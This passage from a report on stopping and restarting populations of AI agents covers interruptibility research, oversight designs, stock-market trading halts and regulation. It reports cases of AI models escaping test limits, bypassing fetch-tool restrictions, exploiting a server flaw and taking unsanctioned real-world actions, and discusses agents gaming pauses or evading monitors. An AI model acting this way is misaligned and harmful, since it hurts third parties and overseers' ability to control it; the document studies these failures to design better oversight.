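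On ten tasks in which agents often got in one another's way, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its results were correct almost as often, within 5%. With locks, one of the two classic methods, agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and were barely faster than agents taking turns. With the other, in which agents discard their work and start again after each conflict, they were slower than agents taking turns and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials.

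CoAgent depends on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification mattered. If mistakes are independent, an agent that receives ten notifications has about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one. The comparison also covered only agents that were still running. An agent removed by its operator cannot repair its own plan, so the agents that relied on it have to make the repairs.

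### What the other agents learn from an interruption

An agent that returns to a checkpoint may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent and its surroundings but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly sends the agent back with a lesson about what went wrong.

Agents can learn harmful behaviour from interruptions during training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars learn by trial and error, with a reward for fast journeys and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.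 Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, since this prevents the braking. Although nobody interrupted Bob's car, its behaviour now stops Adam from braking when he needs to.

An earlier definition, for a single agent, required the agent to learn the behaviour that would be best if the interruptions ended. In a group, the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning often never settles. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at each step of learning. Each agent keeps a table $Q$ of the reward it expects from each action in each state. Let $\theta$ be the probability that an agent obeys an interruption. The group is safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

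- The agents still try every action in every state infinitely often, even as $\theta$ approaches 1.
- The interruptions do not affect what an agent learns from a given situation:

$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $Q_t$ stands for all the agents' current tables. Interruptions may change which situations the agents meet, but not the lesson they draw from each one.

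Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet both conditions with a standard method called Q-learning, provided they explore enough. They store a separate value for each combination of actions, so an interruption changes only which value they update. Agents that observe only their own actions fail the second condition, even in a very simple game.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point only if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1, and its operator's interruptions also force it to choose 1. With probability $\varepsilon$ it explores, choosing at random. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns a point with probability

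$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% when $\theta$ is 0.9. The first agent cannot tell that someone is interrupting the other, so it learns that choosing 0 is almost worthless. An agent that observed both actions would learn that two 0s always earn a point, even if they rarely occur.

The remedy is to tell all the agents after every step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores the second condition. Their proof assumes that whether a step is interrupted doesn't depend on its outcome. If operators marked a step as interrupted only when it ended in a crash, the agents would discard every crash and learn that crashes never happen.

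Discarding every step in which any agent is interrupted becomes wasteful in large groups. If operators interrupt each of 20 agents in 5% of steps, independently of one another, only 36% of the steps remain for learning. With 100 agents, 0.6% remain.

Exploration also declines more slowly when there are more agents. One schedule that meets the first condition sets the probability of a random action to $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt[m]{n}$, where $m$ is the number of agents, $n$ is the number of times they have visited the state, and $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, after 10,000 visits to a state, two agents still act at random there 1% of the time, but ten agents do so 40% of the time. The schedule allows for operators who try to interrupt every agent at every step, so real groups could explore less.

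The proofs cover agents that store their values in a table, have a finite number of states and can observe the whole state. Language models are neural networks, in which learning from one situation also changes behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left the case of neural networks open and warned that a network might adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions create. Even among agents the proofs cover, interruptions can influence which of several stable patterns a group settles into, because the agents get more practice in some situations than others.

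Agents built on language models also pick up information after training, from their own notes and from shared files. Discarding an interruption from these sources would mean deleting every mention of it, including the lesson that AgentRewind keeps to prevent a repeat. The same log entry may record that a command deleted the wrong files, which helps the next attempt, and that a monitor noticed the command, which could help an agent avoid the monitor.

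## Who should have the power to intervene in a population of AI agents?

The operator of one agent often can't tell how stopping it will affect the others. Someone who watches all the agents can judge this better, but may act too late or stop many that were doing no harm. Designers can assign the power to intervene in three main ways: put a guard on every agent, make all agents follow shared rules, or give one overseer authority over all the agents.

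### A guard, a rulebook or an overseer

A guard on an individual agent reacts fastest because it works where the agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If 1,000 agents each have their own guard and one guard breaks, the other 999 guards still work.

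Each guard has little information about agents other than its own. Suppose 200 agents are each updating part of a database, and the guards end all 200 tasks within a minute. Each decision may have been right for the agent concerned, but no guard checked whether the half-updated database still works. If the guards run the same classifier, an attack that gets past one can also get past the others.

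Shared rules make each agent predictable to the rest, as the convention of turning right would have done for the two drones. Agents can apply them at their own speed, without discussing each case. However, the rules cover only the situations their designers foresaw, and they fail if agents follow different versions, as the pilots at Überlingen did when a controller and an onboard system gave them opposite instructions.

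An overseer can handle cases that nobody foresaw. It can compare agents, find the one that is blocking the rest and deal with it first. But it has to gather information before it acts, and its mistakes affect every agent. The central filter for driverless cars was already too slow with 20 cars.

| | Guard on every agent | Shared rules | One overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Can block the next action | As fast as the agents | Slowed by gathering reports and deciding |
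| **Information** | One agent and its surroundings | Whatever agents must publish | Potentially everything, but often out of date |
| **Coordination of fallbacks** | Only if designers plan the guards together | Yes, in foreseen cases | Yes, if it understands how the agents depend on each other |
| **Failure** | One agent loses protection, or all do if the guards share a fault | Agents act on conflicting expectations | Nobody intervenes, or every agent gets the same wrong order |

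US stock markets have used all three together for years. They automatically halt trading in single securities, follow a common plan for doing so, and can halt trading across the whole market.

### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

The halts for single securities followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices rapidly plunged and recovered. Exchanges may now trade each share only within a price band around a recent reference price. A share whose price gets stuck at the edge of the band enters a "limit state", and trading in it pauses if the price stays there. More than 90% of limit states end by themselves within five seconds, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2019).

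A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close.

On Monday 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply when the market opened at 9:30. Trading in individual securities was halted 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold other shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

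A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This trade is difficult when some of the holdings have stopped trading. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts and four of them have stopped. If those four might reopen unchanged or 20% lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 8%. Traders protect themselves by offering less for the fund, which can push its price out of its band and halt it too. In remarks quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, the SEC's chair said some funds appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

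The halts were only part of the problem. Five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Far fewer buy and sell orders than usual sat near the current price, down more than 90% for exchange-traded products. The price of a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares swung wildly even though all of its holdings had opened on time.

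The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8% and the fund's holdings fell 8%, based on real-time trades. The index still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened on the NYSE, even though their shares were already trading on other exchanges. If a third of an index is still at Friday's prices and the rest has fallen 8%, the index falls only 5.3%. An overseer of AI agents could make the same mistake by averaging error rates over a population in which many agents have stopped reporting.

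A market-wide halt might not have been better, though. The S&P 500 fund reached its lowest point at about 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt at the bottom would have prevented trades at inconsistent prices, but it would also have delayed the trades that brought prices back up.

### Restarting was the harder part

The ICI, a trade association for American investment funds, concluded that the halts had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading in a share ten minutes after a pause began, even if the share's main exchange had not yet set a reopening price. Trading could then restart at a poor price and quickly stop again.

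In January 2017, the SEC approved a change requiring all exchanges to wait until the main one has reopened the share, however long that takes, and barring any exchange from resuming without a price band (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). But if a technical fault prevents the main exchange from reopening, it reports this and the others may start without it, with bands three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds. The rule therefore puts one party in charge of restarting and provides a fallback if that party fails.

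The exchanges also aligned their auctions for finding a reopening price. If an auction is extended, the range of permitted prices widens. By April 2019, these changes had worked well in ordinary conditions and in a volatile period in February 2018, but there had been no other day like 24 August to test them.

The rules themselves caused some needless pauses, because when a security opened without a trade, the system could set its band around an inaccurate price. The SEC approved a correction in April 2016 (Federal Register, 2016), and the number of pauses then dropped significantly.

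The bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. The scheduled narrowing at 9:45 caused a correlated fallback, in which a disproportionate number of securities hit their limits, including some whose prices had not become more volatile. In 2019 the SEC approved using the narrower bands from the start of the day. Based on past data, this could quadruple the number of limit states and pauses in the opening minutes, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt. The same order made the system permanent after six years as a pilot and required regular public reports on how well it works.

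Halting AI agents differs from halting trading in a share in several ways. Investors still own their shares during a trading halt, but a halted agent may leave a task half finished. Agents also have no equivalent of a share price for measuring a disturbance. An exchange can refuse every trade in a halted share, whereas a blocked agent may find another route or ask another agent to act for it. Finally, an auction can combine thousands of conflicting orders into one reopening price. No similar procedure exists for thousands of agents with conflicting plans, so restarting them is probably harder.

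### Circuit breakers in a managed market

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a network of agents could together match a human at any task, even if no single agent could. It proposes that agents trade services in a managed market, where operators control every connection to the outside world.

The market would have circuit breakers that respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. At the lowest tier of response, the market might charge more per transaction or limit how often certain agents can make requests. At the highest tier, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

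Slowing agents down is often safer than stopping them, because they can still finish what they have started. A full pause requires deciding which actions are essential enough to continue. For example, refunding a mistaken payment looks like an ordinary transaction, but pausing the refund prolongs the harm. Designers would have to mark such actions in advance, and agents would then have a reason to label their own work as essential.

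Tomašev and colleagues also want authorised overseers to be able to stop a distributed computation. Like a recursive shutdown, this requires a record of all work that agents have passed to others. Some of the overseers would be automated, because people are too slow and a capable system might swamp them with requests for approval. The agents would also need a safe procedure for resuming after an unwarranted stop. Judging by the trading rules, that procedure deserves as much work as the stop itself.

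Barriers within the market would limit how far trouble spreads. For example, an agent that runs code could call one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) makes a similar case for partitions, but warns that a completely sealed market would be useless because a market has to connect to the real economy somewhere. Harm can also escape through any such connection.

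The proposal has several layers of defence, and it assumes that their failures are largely unrelated. Four layers that each miss one harmful event in ten would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But if all four relied on the same activity log, and the log was wrong in 1% of cases, they would miss about one in 100.

Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of monitoring and oversight from agents so that the agents can't exploit them. But agents can coordinate their fallbacks only if each can predict what the others will do, as Xu and colleagues' cars do by calculating one another's braking paths. A market could publish what every agent will do when told to stop, but keep the triggers for that order secret. The triggers could also be public, as price bands are. The SEC relied on traders adapting to those bands, but an agent that can tell a pause is close might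 rush to finish a harmful task first.

Safety checks also slow agents down, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed answer is a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. Nobody has shown that such a market works, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

### Knowing which agent to stop

A circuit breaker can't slow down a particular agent without identifying it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems that would be outside the agents, as traffic lights are outside cars. One such system would give an identifier to each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools. An overseer could then stop the misbehaving copy and leave thousands of others on the same model running.

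A second system, identity binding, would link an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. The link could be available only to authorised parties. Without identity binding, limits are easy to evade. If a market allows each agent 100 requests a minute, someone who registers 50 false identities can make 5,000.

Chan and colleagues also list commitment devices, which would enforce promises between agents. A useful promise for fallbacks might be to hold another agent's reservation for ten minutes after losing contact with it, so that the other agent could pause for that long without losing its place. These devices will matter most once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

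Another proposal, agent channels, would separate AI agents' traffic from other traffic on a website. An airline could then halt bookings by AI agents during a fault while still letting people book.

Identifiers need wide adoption because they help only if other organisations recognise them. Chan and colleagues think that rollbacks and tools that let users intervene in an agent's actions are useful straight away, even if few organisations adopt them. This is true when a mistake stays inside one company, but once another company's agent has acted on it, the first company can restore only its own records, which then no longer match the other company's.

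### Cutting off the internet

A company that controls all of its agents can impose a blanket measure without asking anyone. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

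The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard when it tests their hacking abilities. In one test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

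A blanket measure doesn't require anyone to detect the bad action. Suppose unsanctioned actions occurred at the same rate in 1,000 runs, and a guard caught 95% of them. About 209 runs would involve such actions, and the guard would miss about 10. Cutting off the internet would prevent all 209, but it would also restrict the 791 harmless runs. The rate is probably much lower in most evaluations, because this was a hacking test with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. The lower the rate, the more harmless runs the measure restricts for each incident it prevents.

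It is unclear how much testing the suspension has disrupted. Evaluations that need websites must now use copies or simulations, which may not reveal how a model behaves on the real internet. The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the incidents happened during internal use.

A company can stop all the agents it is evaluating with little risk of disrupting anyone else's work, because outsiders rarely depend on an agent that is only being tested.

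### When a stop comes too late

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a safe stop while it is in use, through a stop button or similar procedure. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. They also argue that regulators who check on agents only occasionally lack the tools to intervene when necessary.

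A legal power to intervene can fail in practice when agents act quickly or irreversibly. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job system made 30 requests a second, so a person who took 20 seconds to notice and press a button would have let 600 requests through. A rollback can reverse some actions after a late stop, but not all. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Switching it off afterwards would not have brought the console back. Irreversible actions need approval or a delay beforehand, which slows the agent down.

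The "safe state" is also hard to define when other agents are involved, because the Act treats each system as a bounded product with its own provider. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk AI systems. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which Gardhouse and colleagues think could delay action against an agent.

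### Stopping an agent that others rely on

Who can intervene also depends on how many organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of shared governance. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop any of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can intervene across the whole environment alone, so the rules have to assign that power. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents. An organisation can stop its own agents and refuse to deal with others, which protects it but leaves a harmful agent free to look for other partners.

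The middle case is the most difficult. Giving customers a veto over stopping an agent is dangerous. Suppose a company runs a payment agent that 40 other companies' agents use, and the payment agent starts charging wrong amounts. If stopping it required all 40 customers' consent, and each could be reached 99% of the time, the stop would fail about a third of the time.

Letting any customer stop the agent for everyone has the opposite problem. If each customer mistakenly requests a stop on 1% of days, the agent stops needlessly on a third of days. Requiring requests from two customers reduces this to 6% of days, and requiring three reduces it to less than 1%. These figures assume the mistakes are independent. If the customers' monitors all run on the same model, three mistaken requests could easily arrive together. A higher threshold also delays the response to a real fault that only one customer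 has noticed.

A workable arrangement could give each party a different power. The company that runs the payment agent could stop it at once without asking anyone, and each customer could stop sending it payments. The operator of the shared environment could suspend it for everybody if the harm was spreading and the company did not respond. Customers would get a warning where time allowed, and would know in advance what the agent does when it stops, such as refusing new charges and reporting which charges it has completed. Their own agents could then hold new orders instead of retrying thousands of times.

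A single party should decide when agents restart, just as other stock exchanges wait for a share's main exchange to resume trading in it. If some customers' agents resume while others are still correcting their records, the agents may charge people twice. The rules should name the party that decides, name a backup in case that party is unavailable, and set which instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, a suspension by the environment's operator could stand until the operator lifts it, even if the agent's owner has told the agent to continue.
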